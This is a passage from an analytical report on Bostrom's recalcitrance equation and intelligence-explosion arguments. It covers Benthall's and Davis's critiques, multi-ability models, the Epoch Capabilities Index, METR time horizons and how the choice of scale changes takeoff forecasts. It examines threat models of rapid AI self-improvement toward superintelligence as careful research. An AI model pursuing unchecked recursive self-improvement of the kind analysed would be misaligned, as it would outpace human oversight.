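He concludes that there would be no intelligence explosion and therefore much less risk of catastrophe. The claim about an explosion follows if the word means exponential growth or faster. The claim about risk depends on the size of the limit, because linear growth can be fast. A machine that gained 50 times the human baseline every month would reach a thousand times the baseline in 20 months, which is a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definition.

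Benthall suggests that recalcitrance could rise because a system would make the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for each new one. Bostrom gives the same reason on page 66, and on page 69 he adds that recalcitrance for whole brain emulations (software copies of human brains) might rise again after an initial fall.

### Deriving recalcitrance from the limits of prediction

Assuming a rising curve is no better than assuming a falling one. Benthall therefore looks for evidence of recalcitrance that does not come from a growth record. He replaces "intelligence" with the narrower task of prediction because, he argues, a system cannot become more intelligent in a field without predicting better in it. If prediction is very hard to improve, he concludes, a machine cannot cause an intelligence explosion by improving itself.

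He represents prediction by Bayes' rule,

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H)/P(D)

This gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing data D. The prior, P(H), is the probability of H before seeing the data. If a machine gives a hypothesis a 10 percent chance and then sees data that is four times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, it should raise that probability to about 31 percent.

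A machine could improve at this task by calculating the rule more accurately or faster, by starting with a better prior, or by getting better data. Benthall argues that accuracy has infinite recalcitrance at the limit because no system can do better than a perfect calculation. Speed has infinite recalcitrance once the program runs as fast as its hardware allows. He calls the prior unalterable because it stands for whatever the machine believes without having learned it from data. He lists the recalcitrance of data as unknown because a machine has to get data from its environment, and how hard that is depends on the environment.

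He concludes from this that improvement through algorithms alone would face prohibitive barriers, and that a machine would mainly need faster hardware and better data. If those became harder to get as the machine improved, its overall recalcitrance would rise.

The weakness is that infinite recalcitrance at a limit does not tell us how far away the limit is. When Benthall posted the paper on LessWrong, one commenter objected that he had shown only that self-improvement must stop somewhere, which few people deny. The commenter cared about what happens near human intelligence. Suppose the greatest possible intelligence is M and recalcitrance is

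R = k/(1 − I/M)

Recalcitrance becomes infinite when intelligence, I, reaches M. If M is twice the human level, recalcitrance has doubled by the time a machine matches a person. If M is a million times the human level, it has risen by only 0.1 percent when the machine is a thousand times as intelligent as a person. Benthall's argument is equally consistent with both values of M. Another commenter, who thought the paper had a point, compared mold growing in a fridge with a nuclear explosion. Both look exponential at first and then level off, but at very different sizes.

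The limits on accuracy and speed can also leave a lot of room for better algorithms. Suppose each hypothesis is a combination of 60 yes-or-no features, so there are about 10^18 hypotheses. A computer that checked a million per second would need roughly 36,500 years for one exact calculation. But if the features are independent of one another, both in the prior and in their effects on the data, a program can treat each one separately and get the same exact answer on the same hardware from 60 short calculations. Features in real problems are often not independent, and nobody knows how many such shortcuts remain, but Benthall's limits don't rule them out. A third commenter made the related point that much of the skill in reasoning lies in finding good approximations when data and memory are scarce.

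The claim about the prior is partly a matter of definition. A machine that has learned from a million medical records can use what it learned as the prior for its next patient. Benthall would count this as an improvement in data. That usage is reasonable, but it means that the prior's infinite recalcitrance comes from the definition of a prior and is weak evidence of how hard it is to improve a machine.

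Benthall's argument also leaves out two of Bostrom's three routes to improvement, content and hardware. He makes no estimate for data, which corresponds roughly to what Bostrom calls content, and he treats hardware as dependent on the machine's surroundings. Bostrom had already said on page 70 that overall recalcitrance could be low even if recalcitrance in algorithms were very high, because content and hardware might still be easy to improve.

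The third commenter on Benthall's post added that, to prevent an explosion, recalcitrance would have to rise at least in proportion to intelligence over the relevant range. This condition is slightly too strict if an explosion means exponential growth, because growth in the table is already slower than exponential at p = ½. But the commenter was right to ask how steeply recalcitrance rises, and Benthall gives no number for it. He calls his case "not a decisive argument", although he promises in his subtitle to refute Bostrom's.

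Despite these problems, Benthall was looking for the right kind of evidence. It is sometimes possible to measure how far a particular program is from the best possible one, as with the 60 features. An estimate of that distance would provide some evidence about recalcitrance before anyone had seen how fast the program improved.

### Useful quantities that began as definitions

The physics equation F = ma, which says that force equals mass times acceleration, has a similar problem. In *Whence the Force of F = ma?*, the physicist Wilczek (2004) points out that mass and acceleration have clear meanings of their own but force does not. He considers the equation formally empty, yet engineers use it to build bridges and send spacecraft to Saturn.

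He explains this by comparing the equation to a common language in which physicists state further claims about the forces that actually occur. Newton had his greatest success in astronomy, where a single force of a simple form accounts for most of the motion of the planets. *Basic Force Laws*, a chapter from an online text, likewise says that defining force so as to make Newton's law true turns the law into a mere definition. The law's real content is that force also has some independent properties.

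Suppose a spring stretched by 10 centimetres accelerates a 2-kilogram cart at 3 metres per second squared. Multiplying mass by acceleration gives a force of 6 newtons. So far the force is a residual, and any acceleration would have given some value for it. Now suppose that the force depends only on how far the spring is stretched. The same stretch should then accelerate a 3-kilogram cart at 2 metres per second squared. If the cart accelerates at 2.5 instead, and friction does not explain the difference, the claim about the spring is wrong. F = ma still holds, because one can always calculate a new force. Wilczek similarly notes that several assumptions taught alongside the equation are not quite true. For example, physicists generally assume that forces do not depend on velocity, but magnetic forces do.

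Economists also calculate a residual when they study growth. If output rises by 3 percent and additional labour and capital account for 2 percentage points of that, they attribute the remaining point to productivity. This number is only a label for the growth they have not explained, until someone uses it to predict something else, such as how much another country would gain by adopting the same methods.

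Recalcitrance could become useful in this way too, if a value obtained in one setting helps predict anything in another. The fact that people calculate it from other quantities is not enough to dismiss it.

### Bostrom's independent reasons

Some of Bostrom's judgements about recalcitrance are residuals, inferred by comparing effort with results. He infers that human organizations are hard to improve from the vast effort put into improving them and the small yearly gain. Other judgements rest on separate evidence. On page 66, he says better diets will do little more for human intelligence because most countries have already eliminated the worst nutritional deficiencies. A doctor could check this reason by examining what people eat, without measuring any trend in intelligence.

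His book contains enough information to estimate recalcitrance numerically. In an endnote on page 268 about choosing among embryos by predicted IQ, he assumes that the predictions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The average gain from choosing the embryo with the highest prediction is then about 11.5 points with 10 embryos, 18.8 with 100 and 24.3 with 1,000. If effort is the number of embryos tested, recalcitrance averages 0.8 embryos per point up to 10 embryos, 12 between 10 and 100, and 164 between 100 and 1,000. This is a toy model, and he explains in the next endnote that gains would be much smaller with the genetic knowledge of 2013. But it gives a recalcitrance curve before anyone has tried the procedure, and later results could contradict it.

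For machine intelligence, Bostrom's reasons are mostly about overhangs. They also don't depend on the growth record, so his verbal argument is not circular, even though the step in Box 4 is. The reasons may still be weak. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* noticed that two of Bostrom's three arguments about algorithms on pages 69 and 70 concern how people might mistake low recalcitrance for high. Those two arguments do not show that recalcitrance would be low.

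One of these, his example of a system with specialised problem-solvers and a general reasoner, illustrates the difference between a residual and an independent estimate. Suppose the specialised part scores 60 on a test, the reasoner scores 20, and the system always gives the better answer. A team of five improves the reasoner by 10 points a month. The system's score stays at 60 for four months, so its recalcitrance, calculated as a residual, is infinite. Then the score rises by 10 points a month, and recalcitrance drops to half a researcher-month per point. An engineer who had tested the reasoner separately would have found this lower value from the beginning and could have predicted when the system would start to improve.

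### Turning the equation into a hypothesis

To make a testable claim about machine intelligence, someone would have to state in advance how recalcitrance depends on something observable, such as a system's current score. They would also have to measure effort separately from the improvement it produced.

Suppose a team of ten raises a program's score from 100 to 200 in 12 months, and from 200 to 400 in another 12. If recalcitrance has the form kI^p, only p = −1 fits. The same team should then need 12 more months to reach 800, and a team of 20 equally able people should need 6. If the team of ten takes 24 months instead, the curve is wrong, but R = O/(dI/dt) still holds because it gives a new value for recalcitrance.

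A failure by the team of 20 would be harder to interpret. If they also took 12 months, recalcitrance might have stopped falling, or 20 people might supply less than twice the effort of ten. Giving both teams identical copies of the program, as in the test for Ana and Ben, would help because they would then start with the same recalcitrance. If the larger team does not improve its copy twice as fast at first, then either doubling the team does not double the effort, or Bostrom was wrong to assume that the rate of improvement is proportional to effort.

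Success would support the curve only for the range of scores that the human teams had reached. Bostrom's forecast also requires an estimate of how much the machine will contribute. *Superintelligence 6* shows how one might begin, using Google's search engine as an example. If employees spend 0.5 percent of their working hours on searches and the engine becomes 10 percent faster, they save 0.05 percent of their time. The next improvement should therefore arrive about 1.0005 times as fast. This figure is calculated from how employees spend their time, not from Google's rate of improvement, so a later change in that rate could show it to be wrong.

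## Whether intelligence can be a single number

The calculation for Google works because a search engine's speed is a single, measurable number. Bostrom's I stands for a machine's overall intelligence, including programming, chess, persuasion and everything else people do with their minds. A machine can be excellent at one of these and poor at another. If the intelligence of such a machine can't be expressed as a single number, dI/dt is undefined, and critics argue that this seriously weakens the case for a fast takeoff.

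### Where critics think the argument fails

Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, objects that Bostrom treats intelligence as a one-dimensional quantity. Davis expects Bostrom to answer that this is only a simplification, but thinks Bostrom's argument "depends rather strongly on this idealization", and that without it there is much less reason to expect a quick step from human to superhuman intelligence.

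Bostrom, following Yudkowsky, says that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a man. He concludes that a machine at the idiot's level would soon pass Einstein. Davis accepts the comparison but not the conclusion. Scientists know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the abilities all people share, so getting a machine from the idiot's level to Einstein's could take longer than getting it from a mouse's level to a man's. Davis grants that processing speed and memory size are one-dimensional, but nobody knows how they relate to intelligence. An elephant's brain is far larger than a mouse's, but elephants have nothing like human power. This objection bears on the claim, in *Superintelligence 6*'s reconstruction of Bostrom's argument, that recalcitrance will not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence.

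In his five-part series *Critique of Superintelligence* (2018), Fodor argues against the claim that a machine's optimization power will grow in line with its capacity. He finds that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in several senses. On page 22 it means the ability to do most or all of the mental tasks that people can. On pages 70 and 76 it is a single quantity, rather like IQ, and on page 107 it is skill at prediction and planning.

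If intelligence means beating people at every mental task, it includes beating them at designing AI. But Box 4's argument requires intelligence to be a single quantity, because only a single quantity can grow at a rate proportional to its own size. A machine with a high value of that quantity might pass IQ tests and be useless at designing AI. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* therefore rates a quick takeoff "likely" if intelligence is one quantity, "highly unlikely" if it is a collection of abilities and "unclear" if it is skill at planning.

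A commenter on the post replied that a machine better than people at everything would be better at improving each of its abilities, and better at improving its ability to improve them. Fodor agreed that it would design AI better than people do. But he pointed out that being good at a skill may have little to do with being able to improve it. A strong chess player does not necessarily know how to write a better chess program. The machine might make its first improvements faster than people would, without each one making the next easier.

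Abilities could also conflict. If every change that made a machine more thorough also made it slower, it might never surpass people in both respects. The takeoff might then fall short of superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as exceeding human performance in virtually all domains of interest. More hardware often eases such conflicts, so supporting this objection requires an example of one that extra hardware would not ease.

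### Attempts to do without the single number

Bostrom had noticed the problem, and in a note on page 273 he says that one could replace the single number with a profile of abilities, which he pictures as "a hypersurface in a multidimensional space". On page 93 he imagines learning that a future AI has an IQ of 6,455. He says we would have no idea what it could do, because it might have special-purpose algorithms for IQ questions and little else.

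*Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that these passages show Bostrom doesn't believe intelligence is one-dimensional. But they don't answer Davis's claim that Bostrom's argument depends on pretending that it is. To answer that, Bostrom would have had to show that a profile of many abilities also tends to take off quickly. The post's author thinks Bostrom's chapter would have been stronger if he had tried.

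In MIRI's reply to Davis, Rob Bensinger restates the argument without the word "intelligence", using a version borrowed from the philosopher David Chalmers. If people can build systems that program better than they do, those systems can build even better programmers, and so on. If programming ability correlates with various kinds of reasoning ability, those abilities should rise too. Bensinger finds this version more plausible than Bostrom's.

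He then divides the problem into five questions:

- Will the first superintelligent AI come from a system that improves itself?
- How much of its improvement will come from an ability, such as programming, that helps to improve that same ability?
- Will the gains accelerate or repeatedly stall?
- Will they spread to other abilities that matter, or leave them far behind?
- How fast will all this happen?

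The question of whether gains in programming spread to other abilities is the most useful addition. A machine could become a superb programmer without getting much better at persuasion or military strategy, which would be an explosion of a kind but hardly Bostrom's takeoff. Bensinger doesn't try to settle the questions in his reply. He also notes that programming may itself consist of several abilities, such as finding candidate programs and testing them, so the problem of reducing intelligence to a single number applies to programming too, and one still needs a scale to say that programming ability is accelerating.

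*Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence* keeps Bostrom's equation but treats intelligence as a list of abilities, each with its own recalcitrance. Optimization power remains a single quantity, like money, which people can spend on any problem. The same effort might improve programming by 10 points a month and persuasion by 1. The author would still expect a fast takeoff unless all the abilities that contribute to optimization power hit roadblocks.

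The comparison with money works while people supply the effort. After the crossover, most of the effort comes from the machine's own abilities, so measuring it requires a rule for combining those abilities into a single amount.

### An example with two abilities

Suppose that AI research needs programming, P, and experimentation, E, which is the capacity to find out whether an idea works. Both start at 1, the level of human researchers. Research improves programming, but experimentation stays at 1. Recalcitrance is constant, at a value that would make programming double every year if nothing else mattered:

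dP/dt = 0.69 × O per year

The outcome then depends on how P and E combine to produce the research effort, O. The table gives the results of an independent calculation for four ways they might combine.

| How the abilities combine | Research effort | Effort after 10 years | Effort reaches 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only programming matters | P | 1,024 | in 10 years |
| Either can replace the other | (P + E)/2 | 32 | in 20 years |
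| Each makes the other more productive | √(P × E) | 4.5 | in about 2,900 years |
| The weaker one limits the work | the smaller of P and E | 1 | never |

If either ability can replace the other, the explosion still happens, but at half the speed. If the weaker one limits the work, programming still improves about eightfold in ten years, but research goes no faster than at the start. So when research needs both abilities, a roadblock in one can be enough to prevent a fast takeoff. The forum post's condition, that every relevant ability must hit a roadblock, is right only when abilities can replace one another.

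Falling recalcitrance would lead to runaway growth in some of these cases. If the recalcitrance of programming fell in proportion to 1/P, as in Box 4, effort in the square-root case would become infinite in 2.9 years. But if the weaker ability limits the work, effort would stay at 1, even though programming ability would double every year.

In a more realistic example, experimentation improves slowly, doubling every three years because people keep building laboratories, and the recalcitrance of programming is again constant. In both the square-root case and the case where the weaker ability limits the work, research effort eventually doubles every three years too, so the slower ability determines the speed of the takeoff. Programming gets ahead of experimentation by a factor of nine in the first case and three in the second, then grows at the same rate. If either ability can replace the other,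 programming determines the speed instead, and research effort eventually doubles about every two years.

Abilities can also improve each other. A commenter on *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argued that several abilities could run away together if they reinforced one another. For example, better programming might improve only experimentation, by automating laboratories, while better experimentation improved only programming:

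dP/dt = aE and dE/dt = bP

Neither ability improves itself, but both eventually grow exponentially at the rate √(ab). If a is 100 percent a year and b is 1 percent, the rate is 10 percent, and both abilities double about every seven years. The point about chess players who cannot write chess programs therefore does not rule out an explosion. The commenter's condition that all the system's eigenvalues must be positive is stricter than necessary. Eigenvalues are the growth rates of the separate patterns that make up the changes. In this example one of them is negative, and both abilities still grow exponentially.

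Fodor replied that interactions among abilities could just as easily hold some of them back, and that Bostrom had not discussed the possibility of reinforcement. The example counters only the claim that an explosion requires a single quantity. Someone who expects an explosion still has to give reasons to think the links between abilities are strong enough.

In Bostrom's example of a system with specialised problem-solvers and a general reasoner, a weak part cannot hold back the whole, because performance depends on whichever part is better. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls Bostrom's argument from this example circular, because it assumes that the reasoner would improve rapidly. According to the post, real systems are likely to need many parts that work together, and people are likely to spend a lot of time balancing them by trial and error. It also notes that a faster computer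 does not speed up an experiment on a physical system.

The last point matters for Davis's dispute with MIRI about speed. Davis says that running a machine faster only saves time. MIRI replies that saving time is the worry, since scientists who thought a million times as fast as people could make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour. Speed is a good candidate for a single number because a machine that thinks ten times as fast does all its thinking ten times as fast, whatever its abilities. But if researchers now spend 10 percent of their time waiting for physical experiments that cannot go any faster, 115 years of progress would take at least eleven and a half years. MIRI's reply allows for such delays, citing a breakthrough that requires a large particle accelerator.

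### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a single score for each of several hundred AI models, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from educational testing, where it allows examiners to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) and α is the benchmark's slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 percent. The slope says how sharply scores rise around that point.

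Epoch illustrates this with WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model with a capability of 140 should get 39 percent on WeirdML and 25 percent on ARC-AGI. A model with a capability of 150 should get 59 percent on WeirdML and 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone. Two models can therefore receive comparable values without being run on the same tests, provided that other models' results connect those tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, describes this as putting models and benchmarks on one numerical scale.

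Like the Celsius scale, the ECI has an arbitrary zero and unit. Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and even those depend on how the scale is spaced.

In Epoch AI's table from about the start of September 2026, the highest score is 162.5 (90 percent interval 159.3 to 165.8), for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. The best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models had advanced by 6 points a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, a few months before that release.

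Globaia's *The Acceleration*, a web page that charts Epoch's data, gives a more recent high of 174, for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. At 14 points a year, the record would have reached only about 168 by then. Revisions may explain some of the difference, since Epoch recalculates every score when new results arrive. GPT-4 from March 2023, for example, scores 126 in Epoch's September table and 122 on Globaia's chart. Globaia also reports a finding by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards, measured on Anthropic's own version of the index.

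These are real estimates of something like dI/dt, which Bostrom did not have. But the ECI gives every model a single number because the formula assumes that one number is enough, an assumption Epoch AI calls "over-simplified". Suppose one model scores 90 percent on a mathematics test and 50 percent on a programming test of the same difficulty, slope and reliability, while another model has the reverse scores. From these results, the index would assign both models the same capability and predict the same score on both tests, somewhere between 50 and 90 percent, which would be wrong for each model on each test. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may have a low ECI even if it is very capable in its field, and publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

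### What a common factor shows

Models that score high on one benchmark tend to score high on others, and one number can summarise that common factor. If they did no better than average on the others, the index would be of little use. But a correlation can arise without one ability improving another, so these scores may not support Chalmers's premise that programming ability correlates with reasoning ability.

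Among children between five and fifteen, height, vocabulary and running speed are correlated because all three increase with age, but teaching a child more words won't make her taller. AI models likewise improve at many things over time as developers use more computing power, more data and better methods. A common factor would appear if a single ability determined performance on all the tests, but also if dozens of separate abilities had risen together. Developers could distinguish these explanations by training a model further on programming alone and seeing whether its other scores rose. The correlation does count against the idea that gains in one ability usually come at the expense of the rest.

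A single scale fits less well when people take the same tests as models. The formula implies that, apart from noise, a test-taker who beats another on one benchmark should beat them on all the others. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) reports that most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, whereas many models do the reverse. On the hardest GPQA questions, a skilled person without specialist training gets 22 percent, slightly worse than guessing, and the best model gets 94.6 percent. To fit people and models on one scale, the Lab had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

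The Lab then described each test-taker by four abilities instead of one. It named them after the benchmarks that depended on them most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks a model carries out on its own) and legacy question-answering. This version was much better than the single scale at predicting scores the Lab had held back.

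The results also make it hard to say when a takeoff would begin. Bostrom dates the start from when a machine reaches the level of a representative adult. On the science axis, every model since 2023 scores above all the human groups, although the Lab thinks this reflects breadth of recall more than skill at doing science. On the puzzle axis, the best models of August 2026 score above the average person in six of the Lab's ten runs and below in the other four. The takeoff's start could therefore be in 2023 or still in the future, depending on the axis used.

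The evidence against a single scale is stronger than the evidence for these four particular axes. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab had results for only 6 percent of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark. Its runs produced different axes unless it added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. The legacy axis may reflect the age of the tests more than a skill, since the benchmarks that define it most clearly have no results from models released after mid-2024. The Lab also cites an Epoch analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, as a sign that models differ along more than one dimension even when people are left out of the comparison.

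The Lab's formula lets a strong skill make up for a weak one, as when programming can replace experimentation. The Lab also tried a formula that requires every skill at once on a benchmark, but the calculation did not converge. A mixture of the two worked only under heavy constraints and made worse predictions. These results are slight evidence that skills can replace one another on benchmarks, but they provide little evidence about AI research, where better programming may not replace running an experiment. A more direct test would give one of two similar research teams much better programming tools, keep the computers available for experiments the same, and compare the teams' progress.

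## How the choice of scale changes the answer

Even if researchers agreed on how to rank every AI system by intelligence, they would still have to decide how far apart to place them. A ranking of three systems fits the scores 1, 2 and 3 as well as it fits 1, 10 and 100. Bostrom's equation requires a **cardinal scale**, on which the size of differences or ratios has meaning, because dI/dt is the size of a gain divided by the time it took.

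The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, thinks far fewer people recognise this problem than recognise the disagreement about what intelligence is. He uses the example of chess, where a player who is 100 points ahead on the Elo rating scale should beat an opponent about 64 percent of the time. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure, strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Odds of 64 to 36 are about 1.78 to 1, so gaining 100 Elo points multiplies strength by 1.78, and gaining 400 multiplies it by 10. A program that gained 40 points a year for 30 years would become a thousand times stronger. Its progress would be linear in Elo and exponential in strength, and Ord sees no clear reason to prefer either description.

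A January 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy uses chess to argue against an intelligence explosion. It calls Elo the "natural measure" of skill and notes that ratings rose in nearly a straight line for over 30 years, while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, the post argues, exponentially better designers will make only linear progress, and intelligence will grow barely faster than linearly. Measured on the strength scale, however, chess performance grew exponentially over the same period, as the inputs did. The post's conclusion may still be right, but the chess record supports it only if a machine's usefulness as a designer rises in proportion to something like Elo rather than strength.

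Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every existing measure of AI capability has this defect. Claims that AI is "improving exponentially", or that a new model was a big leap, require a scale on which an extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, just as an extra degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Lewis thinks no such scale exists for AI.

### One history on three scales

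The following example was invented for this report. An AI system's ability, A, starts at 1 and doubles every year for ten years, reaching 1,024. The effort going into it also doubles every year, from one team to 1,024 teams. The table gives the system's recalcitrance (effort divided by the rate of improvement) on three scales that all rank the system's successive versions in the same order.

| Scale | Score at the start | Score after 10 years | Recalcitrance at the start | Recalcitrance after 10 years |
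|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1,024 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| log₂ A | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1,024 |
| A² | 1 | about 1.05 million | 0.72 | 0.0007 |

On the first scale, the yearly gain doubles whenever the effort doubles, so recalcitrance is constant. On the logarithmic scale, the system gains one unit every year. By the end, 1,024 teams are achieving what one team achieved at the start, so recalcitrance has risen 1,024-fold. On the third scale, it has fallen 1,024-fold. All three rows describe the same teams, systems and dates, but someone who expects a fast takeoff could cite the last row and a sceptic could cite the middle one.

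The general rule is that if B is a new scale for the same ability,

R_B = R_A/(dB/dA)

where R_A and R_B are the recalcitrances on the two scales. As long as the systems keep improving, one can always find a scale that makes recalcitrance constant. One simply scores each system by the total effort spent on reaching it, so that every unit of effort adds one point by definition. Benthall's rising recalcitrance and the falling recalcitrance in Box 4 are therefore not rival claims about the world until someone says which scale they refer to.

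The choice also affects forecasts. Suppose the number of teams stays at 1,024 after the tenth year, and an analyst assumes recalcitrance will keep its latest value. Another 1,024-fold rise in A would then take nearly 1,500 years on the first scale and ten years on the logarithmic one. The assumption in the simpler case in Box 4, that recalcitrance stays constant, is therefore a different hypothesis on each scale. The forecasts agree only if the analyst converts the whole recalcitrance curve from one scale to the other. On the logarithmic scale, recalcitrance doubled with each unit gained, and extending that pattern again gives nearly 1,500 years.

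### What survives a change of scale

The date on which a machine first does a specified task, such as proving a particular theorem, is the same on every scale, and so is the total effort spent by that date. Bostrom distinguishes slow, moderate and fast takeoffs by the calendar time between two levels, so these categories don't depend on the scale either, as long as someone can specify what a machine at each level can do. The "thousandfold" increase in Box 4 does depend on the scale, because on the log₂ scale it is an increase of about ten units.

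Whether growth reaches infinity at a finite date also survives in many cases. Suppose the rate of improvement depends only on ability, so that dA/dt = f(A). A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If the integral is finite, ability becomes infinite at time t*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition, and adds that f(A) must stay positive as A rises so that ability never stalls. For f(A) = A², starting from A = 1, the integral equals 1. For f(A) = A, which gives exponential growth, the integral is infinite.

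In the dated case in Box 4, f(I) = (c + I)I, and the crossover comes when I = c. The integral from there to infinity is (ln 2)/c, which is 18 months for the value of c that Bostrom's assumptions imply. If we measure intelligence by its natural logarithm J instead, the equation becomes dJ/dt = c + e^J, but the integral is still 18 months.

Ord shows that this agreement is general. He calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either grows without bound, the other does too. If one of two similar measures has a singularity, the other has one at the same date. For example, if a machine's strength passes every finite value before some date, so must the logarithm of its strength.

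A change of scale can turn growth that is merely faster than exponential into ordinary exponential growth, as Ord points out in a footnote. For example, the equation dA/dt = A ln A can produce growth of the form e^(e^t), which overtakes every exponential but never becomes infinite. Its logarithm is e^t, an ordinary exponential. From the same data, an analyst measuring A could therefore report accelerating percentage growth, while one measuring ln A could report steady percentage growth. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) also includes a case where capability outgrows any fixed exponential without a singularity.

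Ord's "generation time" also needs no scale of intelligence. It is how long one round of improvement takes, in which one AI system helps to build the next. If the first round takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. If every round takes at least a month, there can be no singularity, even if each round squares the machine's ability. Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to come arbitrarily close to zero. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report them.

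Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time, which does depend on the scale. In the invented example, A doubles every year. On the log₂ scale, the score reaches 1, 2, 4 and 8 after one, two, four and eight years, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, relies on a narrower kind of invariance. His model includes a level of technology, A, that "has no natural units". Efficiency is proportional to A^η, and a second exponent, β, sets how quickly further progress gets harder. Measuring technology by √A instead would double both exponents and leave their ratio unchanged, so he estimates the ratio and doesn't need a value for A. The same holds for other powers of A but not for its logarithm, because efficiency would then no longer be a power of the technology level.

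### When infinity means a perfect score

Two measures can rank systems identically and still not be similar if one of them has a maximum. Ord's example is reliability, which an engineer can measure by the percentage of tasks a system gets right or by the mean time between failures. The percentage can't exceed 100, but the time between failures has no limit.

Suppose that a system fails on 10 percent of its tasks, and steady work reduces this by one percentage point a month. It gets 90 percent right at the start, 95 percent after five months and 99 percent after nine. Measured in tasks, its average run between failures is 10, then 20, then 100. If M stands for this average, it obeys

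dM/dt = 0.01M² per month

which is hyperbolic growth, with a singularity after ten months. At that date the system simply stops making mistakes. With constant effort, its recalcitrance is constant on the percentage scale and falls in proportion to 1/M² on the other. Ord compares this with the singularity that physicists once found at the edge of a black hole, which later turned out to be a product of the coordinates they were using.

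A measure can also become infinite because it is narrow. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make present systems good at everything. Much of their recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a program can check, and they might stop improving at tasks whose answers can't be checked this way. Their measured efficiency could then be infinite while their abilities in some fields remained below the human level.

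### METR's time horizon

Ord extends this warning to a popular measure of AI progress, the time horizon published by METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it by the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given probability. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks against the clock, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses expert estimates for tasks without reliable timings. It then runs each AI on the same tasks and fits the curve

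ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The 50 percent horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, which is 2^(α/β).

A horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works, and an AI with a two-hour horizon cannot necessarily do every job a person could do in two hours. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

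Doubling an AI's time horizon raises α/β, which statisticians would treat as its ability, by only one unit. Ability therefore rises with the logarithm of the horizon, as Elo in chess rises with the logarithm of strength. The horizon still looks less arbitrary than a benchmark score, since an hour is a real unit and four hours are twice as long as two. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated ability with a more flexible model and put it on the same scale as the logarithm of METR's horizons. The two matched almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is an exact match. METR's exponential trend in horizons is thus close to a straight line in ability.

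METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which disputes METR's interpretation, reports an R² of 0.98 for METR's trend. Even a perfect fit would show only how the time horizon grows in hours, not whether hours are the right scale for intelligence.

Multiplying the horizon by a given factor may be harder at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

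Ord describes the horizon as somewhat like a mean time between failures. In his simple 2025 model, an AI has a constant chance of failing during each hour's worth of human work. An AI with a 10-hour horizon would complete 93 percent of one-hour tasks, and one with a 100-hour horizon would complete 99.3 percent. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on this kind of task, however long. Such a system might still be poor at learning from experience or at creative work, and another system might do harder tasks with much less computing power.

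METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It published this notice on 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* found no later update as of 6 October. It lists Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. Opus 4.6's horizon for an 80 percent chance of success is only about 70 minutes.

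### Why the doubling time is not recalcitrance

People often quote the horizon's doubling time as the speed of AI progress. Tadepalli gives METR's estimate as 196 days for 2019 to 2025, and 131 days since 2023. As with the 18-month doublings in Box 4, nobody can infer recalcitrance from these doubling times without knowing how effort changed.

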